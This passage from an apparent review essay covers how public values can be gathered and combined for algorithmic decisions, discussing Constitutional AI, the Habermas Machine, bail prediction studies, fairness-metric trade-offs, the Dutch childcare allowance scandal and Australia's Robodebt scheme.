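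When a donation comes in, each participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings using the Borda count. With three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. If one model ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then B wins with three points to A's two and C's one. If C closes for the day, A and B tie with one point each, although both models still rank A and B in the same order as before. Arrow's theorem makes this kind of compromise unavoidable. The algorithm advises the charity's staff, who see the final ranking with an explanation.

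When tested on records of past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the staff had, without making the service less efficient. Participants trusted it and considered it fair, and building the models exposed inconsistencies in managers' decisions. This is better evidence than the kidney survey that a system can learn rules people would recognise as their own, but it comes from a small group of volunteers, only 15 of whom completed all the individual sessions.

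None of the people who ate the food took part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients knew little about how the food reached them and that the charity did not have their contact details. Employees of food pantries and shelters spoke for them instead. All but one of the participants were white. Neuman's complaint about asking a language model what poor tenants think applies here too, although food pantry staff do at least meet their clients. Letting everyone's model vote is unfair to people who, like these clients, have no model.

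Other projects often give people less influence than this charity did. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers on "participatory AI" and found that most projects asked people about particular settings and left the main design decisions to others. Narrow questions can also protect an unfair arrangement. *What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?* uses the example of school assignment to argue that collecting individual preferences may hold back distributive justice. A parent can rank the schools on a form but can't use it to ask for a better school nearby.

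### Principles written by the public

People can also write the principles down instead of having a system infer them from choices. The AI company Anthropic trains its models with a method it calls Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written list of principles. An early list included instructions to reconsider answers that were, for example, harmful, racist or unsuitable for young children. Anybody can read and dispute such a list, unlike the weights in a fitted model.

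In the first version, though, the company wrote the list. The legal scholar Abiri argues in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) that this asks the public to trust a private firm with political choices. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 Americans instead proposed principles online and voted on one another's. The researchers then trained a model on a list drawn from the widely supported ones. About half the ideas on the public's list also appeared on the company's.

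Selecting for wide support makes sense for a chatbot used by millions of people, but it tends to exclude the principles that social policy has to settle. Almost everyone would vote for treating people fairly, but a principle that families should come before single adults would divide voters and probably be left out. The model would then have to decide what "fairly" means when a family and a single adult apply for the same grant.

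Abiri proposes going much further than an online vote. Citizens would draft a constitution through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations, and the law would require developers to train every leading model in the country on it. He presents this as a thought experiment, which assumes that the training makes models follow the principles. He also accepts that publishing the principles would not explain how a model reached a particular decision, so a tenant who agreed with all of them might still not know why she was refused.

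### A machine that drafts common ground

Discussion lets people change their minds in response to one another, but it can be slow. In the early 2000s, Americans worried that the national rules for allocating kidneys treated older patients unfairly. Repeated public consultations with patients, doctors and others led to an algorithm that weighs ten factors and won praise from doctors and patient groups. The process took 20 years. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) use this case to explain why faster discussion would be valuable. Several of them had helped to build the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements of common ground, and to test it in a 2024 study.

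In that study, up to five people each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The machine then worked through these steps:

1. One language model drafted a set of possible group statements, for example 32 of them.
2. Another model used each person's opinion to predict how she would rank the drafts.
3. An election method combined the predicted rankings and picked the statements to show the group.
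4. The participants ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The machine used the criticisms to draft new versions, and the group ranked those too.

A round took about 15 minutes. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the popularity of its statements. The model that predicted people's rankings was fairly small and dated, but it was more accurate than a much larger general model because the researchers had trained it on people's actual rankings. They warn that such models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would give those people less influence on the result.

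More than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The lead is modest, since 50% would have been a tie, but the machine took seconds rather than the minutes human mediators needed. Participants preferred the revised statements to the first ones, and groups were less divided after the process. The researchers trained the system on data from 2,110 people in the United Kingdom, too few of them over 65, but obtained similar results with a sample that matched the country's population.

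The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the later statements, written after the criticisms, gave minorities more than that. This is reassuring after Koster and colleagues' planner, which was rewarded only for winning votes. But whether a minority deserves extra weight depends on who is in it. Disabled tenants may need it, while a few landlords who oppose any housing rule may not.

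The people in these groups wrote privately to the machine and never spoke to one another, which made it easier to be candid but gave them little chance to build trust. The system also did not check whether their opinions rested on true claims. Tessler and colleagues point out that in a much larger group, a machine rewarded for endorsement might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each, then combining the tables' statements in two further stages. Residents could check each stage. Nobody has yet shown that the method works at that scale.

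Bland statements would be a problem for a housing council even with five people. The mother of two and the pensioner might both endorse a statement that the city should help those in greatest need while respecting people who have waited. That would be real common ground, but it would not settle who gets the last grant. A discussion about rules would need a question that forces a ranking, and evidence from questions about the voting age is a weak guide to how often groups would then agree.

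Some critics think agreement is the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation, so a machine that optimises for it may undermine the free discussion he wanted. It also reports Palomo Hernández's point that the choices of training data, target and method of combining views all reflect an opinion about what deliberation is for. Human chairs have such opinions too, but a chair influences one meeting, whereas the same software could shape every meeting in a country.

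*Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI can speed up the mediator's work, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives. This could let far more people have a say, but it risks losing the rethinking that makes discussion worthwhile, because people who never have to answer an objection themselves are less likely to discover that they agree with it.

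### Adding up or multiplying

All these methods have to combine people's answers, and the way they do so can change the result. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to choose between policies that would help three equally large groups by different amounts. In one case, three proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts, in dollars:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
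|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the highest sum, although it does almost nothing for the first group. The third has the highest product, because the first group's very small gain keeps the second proposal's product low. For groups of equal size, the product ranks options in the same order as the sum of logarithms, which favoured policy B in the earlier example with three places. Moore and colleagues call the sum utilitarian and the product "contractualist", because the latter comes from a theory of how bargainers reach agreement.

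When the two methods gave different answers, people mostly preferred the product's. Without charts, they picked the product's answer 54% of the time and the sum's 17% of the time, compared with 33% for each by guessing. With charts, they picked the product's answer between 67% and 76% of the time. They also preferred the product to Rawls's maximin. This is a good reason for developers to stop adding up scores by default, as many do.

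Moore and colleagues asked people for the "best compromise", which already suggests a policy every group could accept. People might have answered differently if asked which policy would do the most good. The respondents also all lived in the United States. Letting the survey settle the matter is circular. Choosing the product because most people prefer it means combining their answers by majority vote, and that method would need justifying too.

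The choice will often make no difference. The two methods disagreed in 17% of randomly generated cases, but in only 0.7% of cases from a well-known set of dilemmas about self-driving cars. The Habermas Machine's developers faced the same choice. An earlier version of their system could either add up everyone's approval or consider only the most dissatisfied person. They moved to rankings partly because people can sway such scores by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

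### Society in the loop

Engineers often put a "human in the loop", such as a pilot who watches the autopilot, to correct a system's errors and take responsibility for them. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, argues that this is enough when everyone wants the same thing, such as when all passengers want to land safely. When a system affects groups with competing interests, society must also decide which values to trade off against each other, and who will gain and who will lose. He calls this arrangement "society in the loop" and describes it as a human in the loop plus a social contract.

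Rahwan gives the example of a speed limit. A limit of zero would prevent every accident but would also end driving, so regulators look for a balance that the public will accept and adjust it as they learn. Citizens can replace the people who manage these details. He wants similar channels between the public and algorithms, but admits that they are hard to build. Philosophers and lawyers can identify a moral danger without being able to express it in terms an engineer can use, and engineers can't always describe what their systems do in terms a lawyer can assess.

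The methods above help with part of this, because they can apply people's judgements to cases those people never saw. But they also depend on choices that somebody made before asking anyone. Freedman and colleagues decided that three features of patients were enough, Lee and colleagues decided whose models would vote, and the Habermas Machine's developers chose its election method. A city could open these choices to the public too. It might ask residents how to combine their views before any of them knew who would be in the minority, much as Weidinger and colleagues had people choose a principle before showing them their fields.

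### Mediators that can persuade

A mediator that drafts a group's common ground is also well placed to influence the group. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Those systems were used to persuade people, whereas the Habermas Machine's developers trained it to find wording that a group would endorse. The opinions of people who used it shifted, but researchers found no statistical relationship between those shifts and bias in the machine's statements.

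That result applies to a system whose developers wanted it to be neutral. A ministry that hoped to cut a benefit could use the same design with a different drafting model. If none of the 32 drafts mentioned raising taxes instead, the simulated election could not choose that option, even if it counted the predicted votes fairly. The risk would grow if the AI also coached each participant beforehand. Tessler and colleagues suggest such coaching to help less articulate people express their views, but warn that the rapport it builds could make manipulation easier.

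They also suggest showing participants the rankings the system has predicted for them, so that they can correct mistakes. This would reveal whether the system had misrepresented someone's opinion, but not whether it had left out an option. To catch omissions, residents would need to be able to add their own drafts to the ballot, and outsiders would need to be able to compare the machine's drafts with the opinions people had written.

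## Studies that use past decisions to reveal and correct human judgement

Courts, hospitals and ministries already hold records of what officials did, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of cases, whereas surveys and mediated discussions collect what people say they think. Some researchers argue that these records can be used to correct human judgement, because they can show that an official treated similar people differently or followed an unannounced priority. On this view, a learning system can help without having values of its own, by showing people where their decisions depart from the values they claim to have.

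### Bail decisions in New York

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In New York City, this decision depends on predicting whether the defendant would fail to return to court, according to Rambachan and Ludwig's *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (2024). They write that even judges with long experience find such predictions enormously difficult, as people generally do. The law has already set the aim, so the judge is applying a rule, and much of that work is forecasting.

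Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a learning system on the city's arrest records from 2008 to 2013 and compared its choices with the judges'. The comparison is difficult because the records show what happened only to defendants whom a judge released. If the system would release a man whom the judge jailed, nobody knows whether he would have returned to court. The researchers also couldn't assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, because the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the file.

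Their solution relied on the court assigning cases to judges more or less at random, and on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss their court date. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 104 do. The researchers can start with the lenient judge's 900 and let the system pick 100 of them to jail. Because all 900 were actually released, the researchers know which of them missed court. If 45 of the system's 100 did, jailing them would leave 90 missed dates, compared with the strict judge's 104, with 200 people jailed under each approach.

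This method can only simulate making a lenient judge stricter. To study a policy that releases people whom judges had jailed, researchers still have to estimate what those people would have done if released. With that caveat, the estimated gains are large. In one simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

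A judge may also care about things the system does not predict. If she jails people she thinks are violent, and the system predicts only missed court dates, some of her apparent mistakes are decisions made for a different purpose. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes and found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. This answers the objection for the aims they tested, but not for other aims, such as when a judge releases a mother at high risk of missing court because her children would otherwise go into care.

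A stricter test of human judgement is whether any reasonable aim could explain a judge's decisions. The arithmetic that set a risk threshold for housing grants can also be used in reverse, to infer from a judge's threshold how she weighs the possible harms. A judge who jails everyone with more than a 25% risk of missing court is acting as if a missed court date were three times as bad as jailing someone unnecessarily, even if she has never thought about it that way. If she jails some people at 20% and releases others at 50%, no single ratio fits her decisions. She might have a reason to treat them differently, but if they differ only in something that she agrees is irrelevant, she has made a mistake by her own standards.

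The economist Ashesh Rambachan has looked for similar mistakes in New York. He estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic errors when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics, Courthouse News reports in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Some of the other 80% may make such errors too. The estimate is good evidence that data can correct some officials without anyone having to dispute their values.

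### Fewer crimes or fewer people in jail

The bail study's two main results are alternatives, and somebody has to choose between them. Suppose judges jail 250 of 1,000 defendants, and those they release commit 100 crimes.

| Policy | People jailed | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' decisions | 250 | 100 |
| System, with jailing unchanged | 250 | 75 |
| System, with crime unchanged | 145 | 100 |

Either version of the system does better than the judges. But moving from the middle row to the last one frees 105 people and leads to 25 more crimes, or about one for every four people freed.

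New York soon changed its bail rule without using predictions. Yale Scientific describes a reform, in effect from January 2020, under which people arrested for nonviolent crimes could go free without paying bail, whatever their apparent risk. It cites a Center for Court Innovation estimate that the reform could cut the number of people held before trial by 43%, close to the best result in the bail simulation. The two figures have different starting points, and the reform did not guarantee that crime would stay the same (legislators have since amended it). Still, changing the rule could apparently free about as many people as applying the old one much better.

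Yale Scientific also quotes the researcher Dressel, who thinks a person's risk should not decide whether they lose their liberty before a fair trial. If she is right, better predictions would improve a practice that should end. The bail study can't show whether she is right, because the judges and the system were both trying to predict risk.

### A health programme that used cost to measure need

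Researchers studying American hospitals used records to correct a scoring system and a decision its human designers had made, whereas in the bail study the system corrected people. Many health systems offer extra nurses and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are scarce, so the health systems buy commercial scores to find the patients who need them most. The industry estimates that such tools are applied to roughly 200 million Americans a year.

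One of these is the system mentioned earlier that gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found the problem in the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

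The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill.

The cause was the system's label, next year's medical costs. The averages for the whole sample show how far costs and illness came apart.

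| Yearly average per patient | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Medical costs | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses, but their care cost only 12% more. They went to the emergency department nearly twice as often and had fewer ordinary appointments, as one would expect if they had less access to care. Even a perfect forecast of cost would have ranked these patients too low, so more data would not have solved the problem.

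Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the gap would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They worked with the system's developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost. Among patients with the same score, this version reduced the excess illness of Black patients by 84%. It changed what the system predicted, but the method of prediction could stay much the same.

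This case clearly supports the view that data can expose a hidden priority. Few hospital managers would have said that they wanted to help the patients they already spent the most on. But the researchers and the hospitals saw a fault in the numbers only because they thought the programme should serve the sickest. An insurer that wanted to reduce its largest bills could have seen the same numbers and left the system alone. The health systems had also assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from the programme, and changing the label from cost to illness does not test that assumption.

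### What an anti-poverty programme valued

Officials who design a benefit often don't say why some households get priority. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) try to infer the reasons from how the benefit was allocated. A household may get priority because it will gain more from the money, or because the policy favours households of its kind. Both reasons can produce the same list of recipients, so knowing who received help is not enough to tell them apart.

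Suppose a programme ranks two families equally, though its money would do twice as much good for the Garcías as for the Lópezes. A programme that gave everyone equal weight would have put the Garcías first, so this one has in effect given the Lópezes twice the weight. The full model multiplies a household's welfare weight by the value of helping it. That value is the sum of the improvements in consumption, health and schooling, each multiplied by how much the policy values it, plus a fixed amount for receiving help at all. The researchers first estimate the improvements, then search for the weights and values that make the actual ranking most likely.

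They applied this to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month (about $20 at the time) on conditions such as regular school attendance and visits to the doctor. Within each poor village, a poverty score determined which households qualified. The government introduced the programme in stages. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 chosen at random joined in 1998, and the other 186 waited until 2000. Comparing the two groups gave estimates of how much the money helped different kinds of household.

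The most surprising result concerned indigenous households. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022), an earlier version of the study, the poverty score ranked them 47% higher than other households with similar characteristics. But they also gained more from the programme, and once the researchers allowed for this, the implied weight on indigenous households was 11.7% lower than on others. The 2025 version concludes more cautiously that the policy did not give them a higher weight and may have given them a lower one. A critic or a minister who cited the higher ranking as evidence that the programme favoured indigenous families would therefore be mistaken.

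Both versions found that the programme implicitly gave extra weight to poorer, larger and less educated households. In the 2022 estimates, each additional member raised a household's weight by 5.7%. The researchers also surveyed Mexican residents about how such a programme should treat different households, and the answers broadly matched the implied weights.

Not all of these numbers reflect somebody's values. The programme's designers built the score to separate poor households from the rest, before anyone knew who would gain most, and nobody had to choose a weight for indigenous families. Björkegren and colleagues claim only to describe values *consistent with* the policy. In the 2022 estimates, the central value for preventing a young child's sick day was negative, which would imply a preference for children to be ill. Surely no official wanted that, and the estimate was very imprecise.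 The method also treats any outcome that analysts leave out as worth nothing. If officials favoured one group for a reason missing from the model, the model may attribute the preference to another characteristic that the group tends to share.

The 2025 version also found strong evidence that the policy's weights on consumption, health and schooling differed from the families' own. Residents' answers suggested that they, too, favoured some paternalism. A government can learn from these results that it is overriding parents' choices and that the public may not mind.

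The method is more useful for setting rules when used in reverse. In the 2022 version, Björkegren and colleagues started with different aims, worked out which households would get priority under each, and estimated the results while keeping the number of households in the programme the same.

| What the programme aims at | School days missed per child each month | Sick days per young child each month | Consumption, compared with the actual programme |
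|---|---|---|---|
| Actual programme | 0.168 | 0.637 | |
| Schooling only | 0.140 | 0.647 | 0.3% lower |
| Health only | 0.171 | 0.567 | 0.9% lower |
| Consumption only | 0.165 | 0.635 | 2.2% higher |

If the programme had aimed only to improve schooling, it would have put richer households first, because it improved their children's attendance most. A minister who had announced that education was the sole priority might withdraw the statement after seeing who would get the money, and so correct their own judgement. Another minister could accept and defend giving richer households priority.

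These studies need a lot of information. Few benefit schemes begin with a randomised experiment, and without one it is much harder to tell how much each kind of household gains.

### Fairness measures that conflict

Obermeyer and colleagues had to choose a test before they could call the health score biased. They asked whether the same score meant the same level of illness for Black and White patients. Other tests compare how often a system makes each kind of error between groups. They noted that a system generally cannot pass all of these tests, and the reason is arithmetic.

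Suppose a court uses a score to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. Precision is the share of flagged defendants who would reoffend. Detection is the share flagged among defendants who would reoffend, and the false-alarm rate is the share flagged among those who would not. Groups A and B each have 100 defendants, of whom 50 in A and 20 in B would reoffend. The score has 80% precision and 80% detection in both groups, so it seems to treat them alike.

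| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged (80% detection) | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged in total (80% precision) | 50 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Harmless people | 50 | 80 |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 5% |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a flag as one in group B. The general formula, in which *p* is the group's true rate of reoffending, is:

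false-alarm rate = *p*/(1−*p*) × (1−precision)/precision × detection

Multiplying detection by *p*, the share of the group who reoffend, gives the people correctly flagged as a share of the group. For each of them, the score wrongly flags (1−precision)/precision others, which at 80% precision is one for every four. Dividing by 1−*p* gives the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless people who are wrongly flagged. In group A, *p*/(1−*p*) is 1, so the rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. In group B, it is 0.25, so the rate is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. If precision and detection are the same in both groups, the false-alarm rate depends only on *p*, so it must differ between groups that reoffend at different rates (unless the score is perfect or flags nobody correctly).

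Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, demonstrated this conflict for the scores that American courts use to predict reoffending. Critics had complained that one such score, COMPAS, wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than White ones, and its developer had replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both. Chouldechova showed that several such criteria cannot all be met when groups reoffend at different rates, so both sides can have their facts right.

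Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability instead of a flag. They set three conditions. First, among people in either group with a score of 30%, 30% should reoffend, and likewise for every other score. Second, people who would reoffend should have the same average score, *y*, in both groups. Third, people who would not reoffend should also have the same average score, *x*, in both groups. The first condition means that the scores in a group must add up to the number who reoffend. In group A, where 50 of 100 people reoffend, that gives 50*x* + 50*y* = 50. In group B, where 20 of 100 do, it gives 80*x* + 20*y* = 20. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so everyone who would reoffend must score 100% and everyone else 0%. All three conditions can therefore hold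 only if prediction is perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate.

A court can still make any two of the measures in the example equal, at a price.

| Equal measures | Group A: precision, detection, false alarms | Group B: precision, detection, false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and detection | 80%, 80%, 20% | 80%, 80%, 5% |
| Precision and false alarms | 80%, 20%, 5% | 80%, 80%, 5% |
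| Detection and false alarms | 80%, 80%, 20% | 50%, 80%, 20% |

The court gets the middle row by ignoring a random three-quarters of the flags in group A, so it misses 30 more people who go on to reoffend. It gets the last row by flagging 12 more harmless people in group B, which helps nobody in group A. A more accurate score would make the choice less painful, but the court would still have to choose as long as the score made some mistakes.

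The measure that matters most depends on what happens to the people a system flags. If they are sent to jail, there is a strong case for worrying about false alarms, because each one takes away a harmless person's freedom. Missing someone who is ill is the worse error when a flag leads to a visit from a nurse. In welfare fraud detection, a false alarm can lead to an investigation or a stopped payment. Someone has to make these moral arguments before an auditor can say whether a system is fair.

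The rates may also need correcting. Courts usually learn about reoffending from arrests, so if police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, part of the gap between 50% and 20% will reflect the heavier policing. The arithmetic still holds for the recorded rates, but a city might reasonably decide that the gap was the injustice it should deal with first.

### Making the trade-off visible

Defenders of machines can reply that none of this counts in favour of human judges, because a judge with the same precision and detection would cause as many false alarms, and nobody would see them tabulated. A city can test a score on past cases at several thresholds before adopting it, and publish the errors for each group, which would give residents specific figures to discuss. Björkegren and colleagues similarly think their method could move debate from who should receive a benefit to what the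 benefit is for.

This is a strong reply, and it fits the bail and PROGRESA studies, which used statistics to bring out human priorities already present in the records. But using a machine does not by itself make the trade-off visible. Chessen, in *Encoded Laws, Policies, and Virtues*, warns that engineers who concentrate on a system's performance may not realise they are encoding values. His example is a system for drawing fair electoral districts, which could aim for seats in proportion to votes, compact shapes or districts that keep communities together. Each aim would shift political power. He expects that politicians would insist on helping to design such a system, and wants policy specialists to take the same interest in systems that decide who gets food stamps.

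The health score supports his warning. Hospitals across the country used it, and researchers found its bias only after they obtained the scores together with patients' medical records. Developers usually keep such systems secret. A public agency that wanted to be able to detect bias would have to insist on access to the label, the data and the errors for each group before buying a score.

Some errors also go unrecorded once a system is in use. If a court jails a man because a score wrongly predicts that he won't return for trial, he can't prove the prediction wrong, so it won't appear in the records as a mistake. The bail study had the same problem, but researchers got around it because some judges released more people than others. If every court used the same score and the same threshold, that variation would disappear, and researchers would lose the easiest way to check the score. A city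 could keep some variation by releasing a few borderline defendants at random, though it would need to justify the experiment to the public.

### What officials do with a recommendation

The bail simulation also assumes that the system's choices take effect. In practice, a judge usually sees a score or a recommendation and then decides for herself. Her decisions could be better than the system's if she knows something that the file leaves out, or they could bring back the errors that the system was supposed to remove. One way to find out is to compare her results with those that following the score would have produced at the same release rate. The results should match if she merely applies a stricter cutoff to the score, so worse results would mean that her other departures from it are adding mistakes.

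Albright (2024) studied how recommendations affect judges' bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received them in some cases but not others. This variation made it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk information behind it. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased the number of lenient decisions by 50%, which would mean, for example, a rise from 40 to 60 in every 100 such cases.

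Albright's explanation is that recommendations protect judges' reputations. When a released defendant commits a violent crime, people blame the judge, but a judge who followed a recommendation can point to it. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Some judges also followed the recommendations much more than others. If Albright is right, whoever decides which scores produce a "lenient" recommendation has considerable power over who goes to jail. Moving that cutoff works much like changing the bail rule, even though it looks like a technical adjustment.

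In Pokharel and colleagues' study, risk predictions drew undecided participants towards the household more likely to do well. Reputation can't explain this, since the participants were lay people with no careers to protect. Seeing a forecast of success may have led them to think that success was the purpose of the housing. A city that wants its caseworkers to put the worst-off first should therefore be careful about which predictions it shows them.

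## Records of automated rules in welfare administration

The bail studies estimated what might happen if officials relied on a learning system, whereas several welfare agencies have used automated systems on real claimants. Some cases later came before courts, parliaments and auditors with the power to demand internal documents. The resulting records show who made the moral choices, and often who had noticed them.

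### A repayment rule in the Netherlands

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a childcare allowance. Under a law passed in 2005, parents estimate their income and childcare costs, and the tax office pays them an advance and checks their claims later. Parents must also pay part of the bill themselves and be able to prove that they did.

For years, the tax office made parents repay a whole year's childcare allowance if they could not prove they had paid all of their own share of the costs. In an invented example, childcare costs €10,000, the allowance covers 90%, and the parents can prove only €900 of their €1,000 share. A proportionate rule would recognise costs of €9,900, pay 90% of that and reclaim €90. The tax office's "all-or-nothing" rule would reclaim the full €9,000. It applied even to parents who had acted in good faith, according to the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens*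 (2021) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. Demands could go back five years, and some families had received about €30,000 a year.

In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on Dutch bills, recommended a hardship clause so that officials could depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that the tax office had so many payments to make that it had to work like a machine, and that exceptions would be sand in the gears, according to the parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", Tweede Kamer, 2020). Parliament considered adding a general hardship clause but passed the law without one. Elected politicians therefore made this choice openly, eight years before the tax office began using a learning system to select applications for checks.

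Lawmakers did not clearly vote for the all-or-nothing rule. Article 26 of the law stated that "the person concerned shall owe the entire amount of the recovery". This means that parents owe all of whatever sum is recoverable, but it does not set the size of that sum. The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* reports on a second inquiry, which looked into why the scandal had been possible. The inquiry's chair, van Nispen (2024), criticised lawmakers for leaving the article unclear. The law professor Bert Marseille, quoted in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), said that nothing had obliged the tax office to reclaim everything or the courts to approve it.

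The highest administrative court approved it until October 2019, when the court began to require proportionate repayments even though the wording of Article 26 had not changed. This is strong evidence that the harshest part of the rule came from how officials and judges interpreted the law, and that they could have interpreted it differently all along.

In August 2013, officials at the social affairs ministry warned that full repayment was a heavy penalty for parents who did not know they had done anything wrong. The tax office's chief legal adviser described serious problems in a 2017 memo, which parliament did not see in full until December 2020. A month before the government resigned, van Dam (2020), who chaired the first inquiry, said in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* that ministers and senior officials had had several chances to choose differently.

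### What the Dutch risk model added

The tax office's learning system compared each application with past examples of correct and incorrect ones. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre, to calculate a risk score from 0 to 1. Staff received the 100 applications with the highest scores. According to the tax office, they in principle checked every application that scored above 0.8, then those with the next highest scores. A check could delay payment while the family looked for documents. The employee doing the check could not see why the system had picked that family.

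One indicator in the tax office's risk model for childcare allowance was whether the applicant was Dutch. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) ruled in 2020, in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The model treated not being Dutch as a risk in itself and had no indicator for lawful residence, on which a foreigner's right to the allowance depends. The tax office told the authority in 2017 that it did not use nationality to select people for checks, and admitted in 2019 that this had been wrong or incomplete.

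The indicator was dropped in October 2018 because it had stopped improving the model's predictions during retraining, not because anyone at the tax office had decided it was unfair. If it had kept predicting errors, nothing in the training process would have removed it. This fault comes from learning, because each update can change the criteria for suspicion without anyone having to defend them.

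The model affected which families were checked, and the repayment rule determined what a checked family could lose. Suppose 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch families have each made the €90 mistake described above, and staff have time to check 30 of the 200.

| Model and repayment rule | Dutch families checked | Non-Dutch families checked | Total reclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model, all-or-nothing rule | 10 | 20 | €270,000 |
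| Even-handed model, all-or-nothing rule | 15 | 15 | €270,000 |
| Biased model, proportionate rule | 10 | 20 | €2,700 |

A model that treated Dutch and non-Dutch families equally would have spread the financial damage more evenly without reducing it. A proportionate rule would have prevented nearly all of that damage, but non-Dutch families would still have faced twice as many checks as Dutch families.

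Nobody can say how much of the harm each of the two caused. The first inquiry's terms of reference left out risk profiles and nationality, and the Venice Commission said it could not establish causes. But much of the suspicion came from people. A special anti-fraud team assumed that 80% of the parents in a suspect group were "bad" and 20% "good". In its best-known case, it stopped payments to whole groups of parents at one childminding agency and eventually found no fraud. Tax officials themselves also searched their records by nationality.

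Between 2012 and 2019, officials labelled some 25,000 to 35,000 people as having acted with malice or gross negligence, which barred them from repaying the money in instalments. The label was unjustified in 94% of cases. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives an algorithm "a leading role" in the scandal. That seems to overstate its part in the debts, which came mainly from the repayment rule and how officials enforced it, but it is a fair criticism of the discrimination in how the tax office selected people.

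The Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the tax office's use of nationality in *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). In its report for 2023, the regulator complained that "very little has changed" in government use of algorithms, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), published in October by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, describes a dispute over more than 50 of the tax office's algorithms. The regulator doubted that they complied with privacy law, and the tax office considered the claim that they were illegal exaggerated.

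### Robodebt: automation without learning

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm an automated rule can do even without machine learning. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with their yearly income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person could not explain why, a computer divided the yearly income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight.

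Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. She earned nothing while claiming, so she was entitled to every payment. But averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, which would cut her benefit to A$50. The computer would therefore calculate an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and she would get a demand for A$5,850.

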